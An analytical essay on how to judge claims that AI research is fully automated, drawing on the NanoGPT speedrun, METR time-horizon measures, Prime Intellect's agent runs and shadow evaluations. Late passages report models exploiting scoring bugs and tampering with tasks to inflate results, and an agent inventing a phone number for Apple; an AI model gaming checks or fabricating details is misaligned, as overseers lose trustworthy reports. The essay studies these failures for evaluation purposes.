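Presto Automation sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the system completed 95% to 99% of orders automatically at its largest customer's restaurants, and that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that these rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In the first version of Presto's own technology, workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. They still entered about 70% of orders in a more advanced version that Presto began to test in June 2023. One executive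 had warned colleagues that AI was "doing NONE of the work". Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

An AI company could make the same mistake, or play the same trick, by counting its own researchers' interventions but not its contractors'. Payments to contractors would be worth checking. But while a call-center worker can complete a purchase in minutes, a hidden team could not easily imitate an agent that does a week's programming overnight. So hidden helpers in AI research are more likely to supply a few good judgments than to do the whole job, which makes them harder to find in the accounts.

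### Published ideas and the objection that everything builds on people

An agent with internet access can read what people have already worked out. Google DeepMind's team tried Aletheia on 700 problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of them, posed in 1980 and still listed as open, was nearly identical to a problem from a 2012 Chinese contest for high school students. The team left this problem out of its classification because the solution already existed.

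This is a form of contamination, which occurs when a test's answers, or ideas close to them, are in a model's training data or in material it can read. Kirgis and colleagues avoid it by giving agents the research questions of unpublished papers, whose findings are not yet online. Contamination is harder to avoid when agents build on a long public record of human improvements, as in the NanoGPT runs discussed in the next section.

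A claim of full automation is usually taken to cover a limited period, so it can be true even though all research builds on the work of earlier people. We credit a mathematician with a proof even though she learned from thousands of others. In the same way, we can ask whether any person contributed to a company's research between January and June, without counting earlier work.

The reply is right, but a date alone is a poor boundary because a company can stockpile human work just before the period begins. A better rule is to count any work people did for this research, whenever they did it, and to treat work published for everyone as background. When a result closely follows a published idea, the company should still mention the idea so that readers can judge how much the agent added.

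The last possible source of human work is the ideas that outsiders publish during the six months. If the agents read all the new papers and would soon get stuck without them, the company may have automated its own research while still relying on researchers elsewhere, and its claim should include both facts. An examiner could measure this reliance by giving some of the agents only papers from before January and comparing their progress with that of the rest.

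### Making the human part visible

A company can state before the run which interventions it will allow and how it will count them. If it decides afterwards, it will be tempted to choose the definition that gives the smaller number. In the iPhone app experiment, the agent needed five interventions, but Kapoor and colleagues counted only one as unnecessary, the one made when the agent could not find login details it already had. The others included restarting the harness after a crash, logging in where Apple blocks automated clicks, and making sure that the agent asked for approval before publishing, as Apple's rules require. Either count is defensible, and readers can choose between them because the team described what happened.

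Full logs also help. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for methodological flaws in AI-generated research, such as selective reporting. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when given only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when given the logs and code. They did not test for hidden human help, so the figures may differ for that. Logs of long runs can also be too long to read in full. In the app experiment, the agent gave Apple a made-up phone number, and the team noticed only in a later round of review. Companies also have good reason not to publish logs that contain their methods, though they could let an independent auditor read a sample in confidence.

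Counting attempts is simpler. The company registers every run before it starts and reports how each one ended. Feng and colleagues gave such a total for the Erdős problems, where Aletheia autonomously solved four open questions out of 700, or about 0.6%. Without that total, readers could not tell how rare success was.

Feng and colleagues propose two scales for rating AI mathematics. One measures autonomy, from "primarily human" through collaboration to "essentially autonomous", and the other measures novelty, from negligible to a landmark breakthrough. They also suggest attaching a "human-AI interaction card" to each result to document the exchanges that led to it. They rate the eigenweights result as essentially autonomous and publishable, although people chose the problem and wrote the paper. "Essentially autonomous" is a fair label for the mathematical content, all of which the AI generated,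 but it would be misleading for the whole project.

*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) deals with this by labelling four stages separately, from formulating the question to writing up. For a company's claim, it is more useful to label each kind of task separately, because an average can hide the work that still needs people. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a language model's developers did this for their own work. On a scale of 1 to 5, they put running experiments at level 4 but designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms at only level 2.

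The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. Level 4 on Epoch AI's scale still needs human supervision. In *ZGCM-1*, the AI at level 4 works independently towards objectives that people set, and only at level 5 does it choose the objectives. In *AutoResearch AI* (2026), whose scale runs from 0 to 4, level 4 gives the AI control of the workflow and authority over validation. A company that announces "level 4 research" could mean any of these.

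## A worked case: AI agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The researcher Keller Jordan runs the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. All entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the clock stops when the model reaches a loss of 3.28 on web text it has not seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one. At a loss of 3.28, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens (e^3.28 ≈ 26.6). According to a copy of the contest's description on Ecosyste.ms, the target comes from Andrej Karpathy's replication of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and the replication took 45 minutes to reach it.

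Contestants may change almost everything else, from the model's design to the low-level code that runs on the chips. Every record comes with the changed code and a description, and often with the papers behind the idea, so outsiders can see who contributed what. They can rarely do that for work inside a company. Some of the work has also proved useful outside the contest. For example, Muon, an optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training), originated in the speedrun and was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

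The contest also gives a rough idea of how much human work each gain costs. METR (2026) put the total at about 1,650 hours for the 82 records up to April 2026, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and a language model's estimates from the code changes. In the later part of the contest, a 1% improvement took around 16 hours. The two contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One also spent some 500 hours in a year thinking and chatting about ideas, work that does not belong to any particular record. (METR uses the estimates to calculate an "expenditure horizon", which the next section explains.)

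### Four records that name an agent

In April 2026 METR published a classification of the first 77 records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, rated each record on how non-obvious the idea was (depth) and where it came from (provenance).

| Scale | Level | Meaning | Example |
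|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer |
| Depth | Deep | A novel idea, or a non-obvious use of one from another field | Giving each layer of the model extra information about pairs of tokens |
| Depth | Moderate | A change that takes expertise to adapt | Varying the amount of text per training step in three phases |
| Depth | Shallow | A changed setting or a new library | Upgrading PyTorch, the software that runs the training |
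| Provenance | Invented | The core idea originated in the speedrun | The Muon optimizer |
| Provenance | Adapted | Existing work with significant changes | Connections between layers in a pattern from an older network design |
| Provenance | Imported | A technique taken directly from a paper or library | The Flash Attention 3 library |

Shallow and moderate changes made training about 21 times faster. Since speed-ups multiply, deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ones 3.0 and invented ones 1.6. But invention became more common once contestants had caught up with published research. One of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. An agent that was good at borrowing ideas could have done very well in 2024 but found the contest much harder in 2026.

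AI agents are credited with four of the 77 records: Hiverge, Locus, Aster and Station, all specialized systems that companies built for this kind of work. These records cut the training time by 1.2%, 0.9%, 0.5% and 1.3%, according to *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), which lists the size of every record since January 2025. METR rated all four shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. It adds that many recent human records look similar, so four cases cannot show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

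The official history credits a person alongside the agent in all four cases. That person may have suggested the idea or may only have submitted the code. METR could not tell how closely people had directed the agents or how much computing power the successful attempts had used. It also could not tell how many attempts had failed, because the public record has survivorship bias and contains only ideas that worked. The count could also miss help from AI. METR counted a record as an agent's only if the official history named one, so a contributor who got an idea from a chatbot would count as an unaided human.

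METR also warns against reading too much into results from such a small model. The speedrun's model has 124 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and some tricks that work at that size don't help a model with 100 billion. The contest covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so it doesn't test how well agents do the rest of AI research.

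### Agents that already knew the answers

Contamination is a particular problem here because the contest publishes its solutions. In its July study, METR originally started agents from record 12, set in November 2024. One ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, whose training data extended to January 2026, when dozens of better solutions were already online. The model could name specific later records when METR asked. During the run, it wrote "Let me apply known speedrun improvements" and chose the change that had set record 14.

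GPT-5.5 was harder to judge because its changes closely resembled records 18, 22 and 24, but it never mentioned remembering a solution. METR could not tell whether it had remembered them or rediscovered them. The run log would show no human help in either case, so an outsider could easily credit the agent with ideas that people had published more than a year earlier.

METR excluded those runs from its evidence and started again from record 78, set in March 2026. It asked the models about later records, and none of them knew any. Six models could spend up to $10,000 each over five days. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the two best models' ideas worth accepting and particularly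 liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

Asking a model what it knows is a sensible but weak check, since a model may use an idea that it does not name when asked. Even with a recent starting point, the training data still contains thousands of research papers. A company at the frontier needs improvements that nobody has published yet, and an agent's success at recovering old improvements is only indirect evidence that it can find new ones.

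### Prime Intellect's two weeks in May

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger attempt. The company used a different track of the contest, in which contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings. The score is the number of training steps (updates to the model) needed to reach the target, not the time. Over two weeks, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 carried out about 10,000 training runs. These used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, equivalent to about 42 chips running day and night. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, against a human record of 2,990.

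Prime Intellect also disclosed about 100 human interventions. Most were people checking what an agent was working on, a job that a monitoring agent later took over. Checking alone does not change what an agent does, so many of the 100 would not strictly count as interventions. But people also stepped in when the agents broke the contest's rules, concentrated too much on one method or needed a restart. The company said one early message "mattered a lot". It repeated an instruction that had been in the agents' files from the start, to keep improving after each new record. Until then, the agents had treated beating 3,500 steps as enough.

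Claude kept stopping to ask for direction, despite instructions not to, and lost about 22 hours this way in the first phase. Once, it said it had run out of options and did nothing for two and a half hours, until someone wrote "let's keep the loop running", a message that a timer could have sent.

Another restart had a much larger effect. The person who restarted Claude supplied no research idea, but when Claude started up again, it looked through the contest's public submissions and found Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon by a contributor who goes by nilin. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during a run, and Prime Intellect says Claude got the idea mostly because people had to restart it. Both agents' final recipes included Contra-Muon.

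The company also tried a phase that required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. In the later phases the agents could borrow ideas again and their results improved. People had overtaken them before the final overnight run, which won the record back. Prime Intellect concludes that the agents are very good at searching and combining methods but need human records to keep improving. The novelty phase supports this, but it was a harsh test. METR classifies two thirds of the later records on the main track as imported or adapted, so most human contributors would have failed the novelty check too.

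Whether this was "autonomous AI research" depends on the definition. It was not full automation if that means no human involvement, because people took part. It would probably also fail Manifold's test, which allows fewer than ten short instructions per paper. It fits level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, because people still supervised the agents. It scores very high on the share of tasks done by AI, because the agents ran the experiments and Claude wrote most of the first harness.

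In the dispensability sense, the answer depends on which people are removed. The staff who watched the agents look fairly easy to replace, since a simple program could restart an idle agent and make it check for new submissions every few hours. The outside contributors look much harder to replace, because the agents would probably have stalled well short of the record without Contra-Muon and similar ideas. A company could truthfully say that the same project needed almost nobody on its own staff, without mentioning how much it depended on outside contributors such as nilin.

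### The August runs without internet access

In August the company tried again under stricter conditions. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models, each run on eight H200 chips. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closed most of the gap:

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 ≈ 81.7%

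This time the agents had no internet access, so they could not find new human ideas after a restart. Every agent received the same short prompt at the start and again if it got stuck, which left little room for hints.

The company also made it harder to set a record by luck. Training involves random choices, which are determined by a number called a seed. An agent that can pick its own seeds can rerun a mediocre recipe until it happens to do well. In the August runs, a claimed record had to average a loss below 3.27859 over eight training runs on fixed seeds, slightly stricter than the usual 3.28. Prime Intellect estimates that luck alone would get a recipe through about once in a thousand tries. The agents could not edit the program that checked the result.

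GPT-5.5 took part in both studies. Working alone in August, it reached only 3,234 steps in a run of about a day. In May it reached 3,296 before the two agents exchanged notes, 3,205 afterwards, and 2,950 once it also used Contra-Muon and other recent human ideas. It had far more time in May, and the two studies checked results differently, but it seems likely that most of the improvement below 3,200 depended on ideas from Claude and from people.

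None of the August runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models arrived at the same winning ideas, which resembled published ones, and that the best models stood out by how they experimented. The rulebook overstated how much results vary by chance, and 62 of about 100 runs measured the variation themselves. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that made results worse individually but better together. The stronger models in August also regularly removed parts of a recipe that no longer helped, which agents had rarely done in May. These practices are a large part of good experimental research.

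It is unclear how independent the result was. Cutting off the internet does not remove what a model has already learned, and the models' training data ended at different dates. Prime Intellect had put its May logs online, so a model with recent enough training data could have learned from those too. The company also told the agents that a better method existed. Record holders don't know whether their record can be beaten, so they may give up a search that an agent in this test had good reason to continue.

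People also designed the harness and the rules, partly in response to how earlier agents had cheated or wasted runs, and they adjusted the restart system during the experiment. The company usually started at least three attempts per model, and after about 24 hours people chose the most promising one to continue. Two attempts by the same model were typically about 54 steps apart at that point. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of three would be about 40 steps ahead of the average attempt. That lead could change the order of two similar models, but it is small compared with the 564 steps that Fable 5 gained.

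The human side of the comparison is also somewhat uncertain. The 2,600-step result was still awaiting acceptance, and whoever produced it could have used AI or built on the agents' public entries from May.

### From 9.3% to 81.7%

*NanoGPT-Bench*, from Intology, the company behind Zochi and Locus, found that Codex, Claude Code and a system called Autoresearch recovered only 9.3% of human progress. The agents used most of their computing power to tune settings. Claude Code and Autoresearch considered new algorithms more often than Codex did, but tended to avoid implementing them. According to Prime Intellect, the agents had about 2.7 days on one machine with eight H100 chips and no internet access, while the human progress had taken five months.

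The two percentages measure different things. *NanoGPT-Bench* measures progress against five months of human work, while Prime Intellect measures it against the gap between one baseline and one record. But the model and the running time probably explain much of the difference between the percentages, because results varied almost as widely within the August study. The table uses the results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

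| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed at the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (best harness) | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Someone who had tested only GPT-5.5 would have reported about the same figure as Intology. Kimi K3 also scored higher in one harness (52%) than in another (46%). So the low score fairly describes some agents under a short time limit, but it is a poor guide to what the best ones could do by August.

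Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap but was still 126 steps behind the human record. The percentage does not measure how much of the research it did, because the last hundred steps may be much harder to remove than the first. Claude and Codex had beaten the human record of the time in May, but they had human ideas to draw on. A claim of full automation would need a run that beat the best human result without access to recent human work, and neither study had one.

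### A record by one person

Agents continued to make progress on the main track, which is scored by training time. In June a post collected by Backlist reported that a system from Recursive, the startup Clark mentions, had cut training time by about 3%, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. That is a larger reduction than in any of the four earlier agent records.

Then on October 28 Brunborg announced a cut from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. The new method uses the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle while the H100 chips did the training. They build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints are especially useful for quotations and other passages that appear too rarely for the model to learn from training alone.

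The new record reduced the time by 83%, slightly more than the 81% from all the other records since January 2025 combined. Counting records would credit Brunborg with one and the agents in METR's classification with four, although those four together saved less than 4%. The trick may not help large models, and the record doesn't show that an agent could never have found it. But it is relevant to how long a test of whether researchers are dispensable should last. Before the last two records on Brunborg's list, no single record since January 2025 had saved much more than 8%. A company that removed its researchers for six months during that period might have seen little difference simply because they wouldn't have found an idea this large in that time anyway.

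## What tests of research ability can and cannot show

The speedrun covers one narrow kind of research. Evaluators also use broader tests, and a company that announced full automation would probably cite its models' scores on them. Those scores would prove the claim only if they were obtained without cheating, the model did as well on the company's own unpublished problems, the tests covered every part of research, and the company had actually handed the work over to the model. No test can show that the company has handed the work over, and published evidence casts doubt on each of the other three conditions.

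### People and agents against the same clock

RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, was an early attempt to compare AI agents and people fairly. It has seven machine-learning engineering problems, each of which a program can score. People and agents get the same problem and the same time limit. METR published data from 71 attempts by human experts, along with results for two models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

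The winner depended on the time limit. In the original paper, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents found the quick improvements and then stalled, while the experts kept making progress. Someone who had seen only the two-hour results could have concluded that AI had overtaken research engineers in 2024.

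*WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that the human participants in RE-Bench were allowed to use AI assistance, so an agent that lost to them might still have beaten people working alone. But people with AI tools are the right comparison for a claim of full automation, because a company that kept its researchers would give them those tools.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then has the models attempt it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve for each model, which predicts the chance of success from the human time. The curve can be written as

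P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and *b* is 1. It would complete 80% of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can be trusted with a day's work, or that it works for 12 hours.

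METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. Then the test suite began to run out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs tasks a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones. The suite already had few very long tasks, and the human times for them were often guesses.

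ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain. If METR's testers differed in speed from typical experts by about as much as people normally differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If stronger testers did the harder tasks, the doubling time might change too, but the public data could not show whether they did.

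A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

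The trend in the METR graph is good evidence that models keep getting better at well-specified software tasks. Forecasters may have relied on it too heavily, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* goes too far in arguing that one can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. It is less clear how far the trend carries over to a company's own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives Naam's internal figures as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which implies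 benchmark-based horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours.

Those ratios are rough, because Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from a general index of AI capability and the tasks that employees give to AI are not a random sample of research. But the gap would have to be far smaller before anyone could treat a time horizon measured on a test suite as the length of task a company can hand over to AI.

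### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR updated its tests on November 20, 2026. The new suite has more open-ended tasks than the original and includes tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly released models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

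Progress has been very fast on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubled every seven months.

The models did worse on tasks where someone had to judge the result. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". However, METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, so a design could evidently clear the bar without being worth using. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task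 that also has no answer key but has little direct connection to AI research.

These results are a reason to be cautious about claims that rest on coding scores, but they are too limited to show how long the weakness will last. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and there are only a few judgment tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year could be the start of a rapid rise or one small step on a coarse scale.

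A plausible reason for the difference is how companies train models. They rely partly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This is easiest when a program can do the scoring. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Test designers also favor tasks that a program can score, so most available tests cover the part of research where AI is strongest.

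### When a person becomes the better buy

A time horizon doesn't specify how much the agent may spend, and it counts each task as either passed or failed. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure, the expenditure horizon, that avoids both problems for work with a numerical goal. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice only when the budget is smaller than that.

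Suppose an agent speeds up a program by 1% for $1,000 and then finds nothing else, however long it runs, while a person charges $2,500 for each 1%. With $1,500, you get a 1% speedup from the agent but only 0.6% from the person. With $5,000, you still get 1% from the agent but 2% from the person. The agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500, the budget at which the two do equally well.

The $2,500 is METR's real estimate for the NanoGPT speedrun, based on about 16 hours of work at $150 an hour and rounded up slightly. METR estimated that the agents it tested on this task had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. The best agents were therefore a sensible way to spend the first couple of thousand dollars, but a team with a larger budget would have done better to hire a person.

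METR compares this with picking apples. A picker who can reach only the low branches works quickly at first but then runs out of fruit, and a second picker of the same height doesn't help. Agents with a similar limitation would beat people on small time budgets and lose to them on large ones, as happened in RE-Bench.

The measure also suggests that an outsider should check whether an agent has an expenditure horizon at all. It has none if it is better value than human researchers at every level of spending, so that the two curves never cross. METR notes that if this became true across all frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions, including Cotra's parity milestone. A company that claims full automation could publish such curves for a range of its own problems.

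But the curves would be hard to draw for much of the work, because they require a number to improve and fairly steady progress. A field that advances through an occasional breakthrough after months of failure gives no smooth curve for people or agents. METR's estimate of human costs is also very uncertain, though a uniform error in it would probably leave the ranking of the agents much the same. The comparison leaves out people working with agents, who may do better than people or agents alone.

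### Two unpublished papers and six days

A shadow evaluation gives an agent the research question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. Kirgis and colleagues published the first two in August 2026, using questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS. One question was about the personas language models take on and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when tabular data have drifted beyond what a prediction model can handle.

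The authors wrote out their questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budget. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. Each agent had $3,000 of model use, further credit for renting chips, its own computer and full web access. It could delegate work to subagents and send drafts to several AI reviewers.

People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in the harness, extended the five-day deadline by a day because the agents had submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer still rated a "Weak Reject", and finally asked for a rewrite because the papers were nearly unreadable. These interventions all helped the agents, though none supplied a research idea, so they give no reason to discount the agents' failure.

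The agents completed all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled finished papers. Before the test, nine of the eleven coauthors who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The research was much weaker. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the graders gave the persona paper a 2 and the other paper a 1. One grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tested a few signals, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". The graders did like that the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and they found a few minor results interesting.

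Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five ways in which the agents went wrong:

- They misjudged what makes a paper publishable. They abandoned good hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, then presented the negative results as substantial findings.
- They answered criticism with caveats. The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents narrowed their claims and kept the flawed experiments.
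- They rarely turned back from a dead end. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.
- They had little sense of time or money. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

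Two papers are a very small sample, since agents that could succeed at half of such questions would still fail both about a quarter of the time. But the team repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. The logs also contain much more evidence than the two grades. For example, bad luck alone does not explain why an agent would stop exploring after five of 42 planned hours.

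The graders may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers, because they knew that AI had written the papers and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The graders had spent months on their own papers, and the agents might have done better with months instead of days. But the agents left half their money unspent, so they may need something other than a bigger budget.

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for taking a side in the debate about self-improving AI, which could influence their work. They recruited coauthors with different views. A reader replied that the study had tested Opus 4.8 and OpenClaw together. With a better harness, the same model might get better at managing time, deciding when to stop exploring and acting on reviews. The Codex run makes this less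 likely but doesn't rule it out. Both models have since been overtaken, and the team plans to test newer ones.

The more important disagreement is over whether companies need this kind of research at all. Clark thinks most progress comes from scaling up systems and fixing what breaks, and the agents were good at fixing what breaks. Kirgis and colleagues concede they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions. An outsider cannot settle this from the two papers, but it would help to know what a company's researchers spent their time on in the year before it claimed to have automated their work.

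### More tasks, other judges

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) covers many more questions in less depth. Its benchmark, AutoResearchEval, has 100 tasks based on published papers in seven scientific fields. Each task describes what was known and what remained puzzling, but leaves out the paper's findings. Seventy tasks are open-ended and thirty have a measurable target. Each of eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task once, from planning to a final check of its own report, for a total of 800 runs.

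Experts could not read all 800 runs closely, so an AI judge examined the code, logs, data and reports and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge's agreement with them was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that read only the transcript, in one pass, scored 0.53. Some failures cannot be detected from the report alone, such as when an agent describes a method it never ran.

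The failures occurred at every stage, but Fei and colleagues trace them to one main weakness. The agents did not reliably check what they wrote against what they had found, or check whether their approach was sound. Agents in the shadow evaluations failed in a similar way. Fei and colleagues attribute the weakness to the models because it appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness, but their design cannot really show this, because no model ran in more than one harness. Six ran in Claude Code, and the other two each ran in a different harness. The tasks also came from published work, so the answers may have been in some models' training data.

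ResearchGym, another benchmark from 2026, removes the central method from published AI papers but leaves the data, the earlier methods and the scoring code. The agent has to invent a method that beats the earlier ones. An agent using GPT-5, now an old model, did this in one of 15 runs. The benchmark can score an original idea clearly, but it gives the agent a problem already known to be solvable and a measure of success that has already been chosen.

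Blind peer review, as in the AI Scientist-v2 submission, uses independent judges instead of a scoring program. But the judges have only a few hours, and NeurIPS does not expect them to verify every line, as Kirgis and colleagues note. Luck also affects their decisions, as the experiments with two committees showed. The original authors in a shadow evaluation know the question far better but are less independent. A company could reduce these problems by fixing the number of attempts beforehand and asking outside experts in the same subject to grade a mix of papers by agents and people.

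None of these tests requires the agent to decide which questions are worth answering. TASTE, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), comes closer by having a model choose between two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, random guessing would typically score about five points above or below 50%, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. In a rerun in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

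TASTE's labels record which project experts preferred rather than which turned out better, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. But a company that cited high scores on coding tests as proof that AI can direct its research would still have to explain the TASTE results.

### What nobody tests

The table compares the tests with Epoch AI's six phases of research. "Partly" means the agent makes some of the choices in that phase and people made the rest.

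| Test | Decide | Design | Build | Run | Analyze | Communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | No | Partly | Yes | Small runs | Partly | No |
| Expenditure horizon on NanoGPT | No | Partly | Yes | Small runs | Partly | No |
| METR's evaluation-design task | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| ResearchGym | No | Yes | Yes | Small runs | Yes | No |
| AutoResearchEval | Partly | Yes | Yes | Small runs | Yes | Yes |
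| Shadow evaluations | Partly | Yes | Yes | Small runs | Yes | Yes |
| TASTE | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |

The column for deciding is the weakest. In a shadow evaluation, the agent picks an approach to a question that people have already chosen and funded. In a company, someone has to divide scarce computing power among dozens of projects, stop one that has taken months of work, or risk a large training run on a result from a small model. These decisions are hard to test because the outcome takes months to appear and nobody learns what the rejected projects would have produced.

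Testing agents on past decisions could solve part of the problem. A company could give an agent the internal documents its managers had in, say, early 2025, ask it to allocate the computing budget, and compare its choices with the managers' choices and with what happened later. The model must not have learned the outcome in training, which rules out projects that became well known. The comparison would also cover only projects the company pursued. Still, this test would be closer to the real job than choosing between two written proposals.

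The tests also leave out large training runs. An agent that can restart a crashed experiment on eight chips may not notice that a run on thousands of chips is slowly going wrong, and mistakes at that scale are far too expensive to repeat many times in a benchmark.

### Scores that are too high

A model can score well on a test by cheating. In June 2025 METR reported that recent models were exploiting bugs in its scoring code or tampering with the setup of tasks, even though they could recognize that users would not want this. On RE-Bench, METR detected such cheating in 39 of 128 runs by OpenAI's o3 (about 30%). Accepting the raw scores would have credited o3 with engineering it had not done. Cheating is easiest when there is a fixed score to manipulate. Kirgis and colleagues looked for it in the shadow evaluations and found no significant cases. The agents there tended to drop their more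 marketable claims and report negative results instead.

Honest work can also pass a test and still be unusable. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in public software and automated tests check the fixes. According to METR's *Notes*, in March 2026 METR asked maintainers of such software to review fixes that had passed, and they would have rejected roughly half. If 80% of an agent's fixes pass the tests, then perhaps 40% are good enough to use as they stand. More careful prompting or a round of human feedback might make some of the others usable, but a claim of full automation would have to count that feedback as human work.

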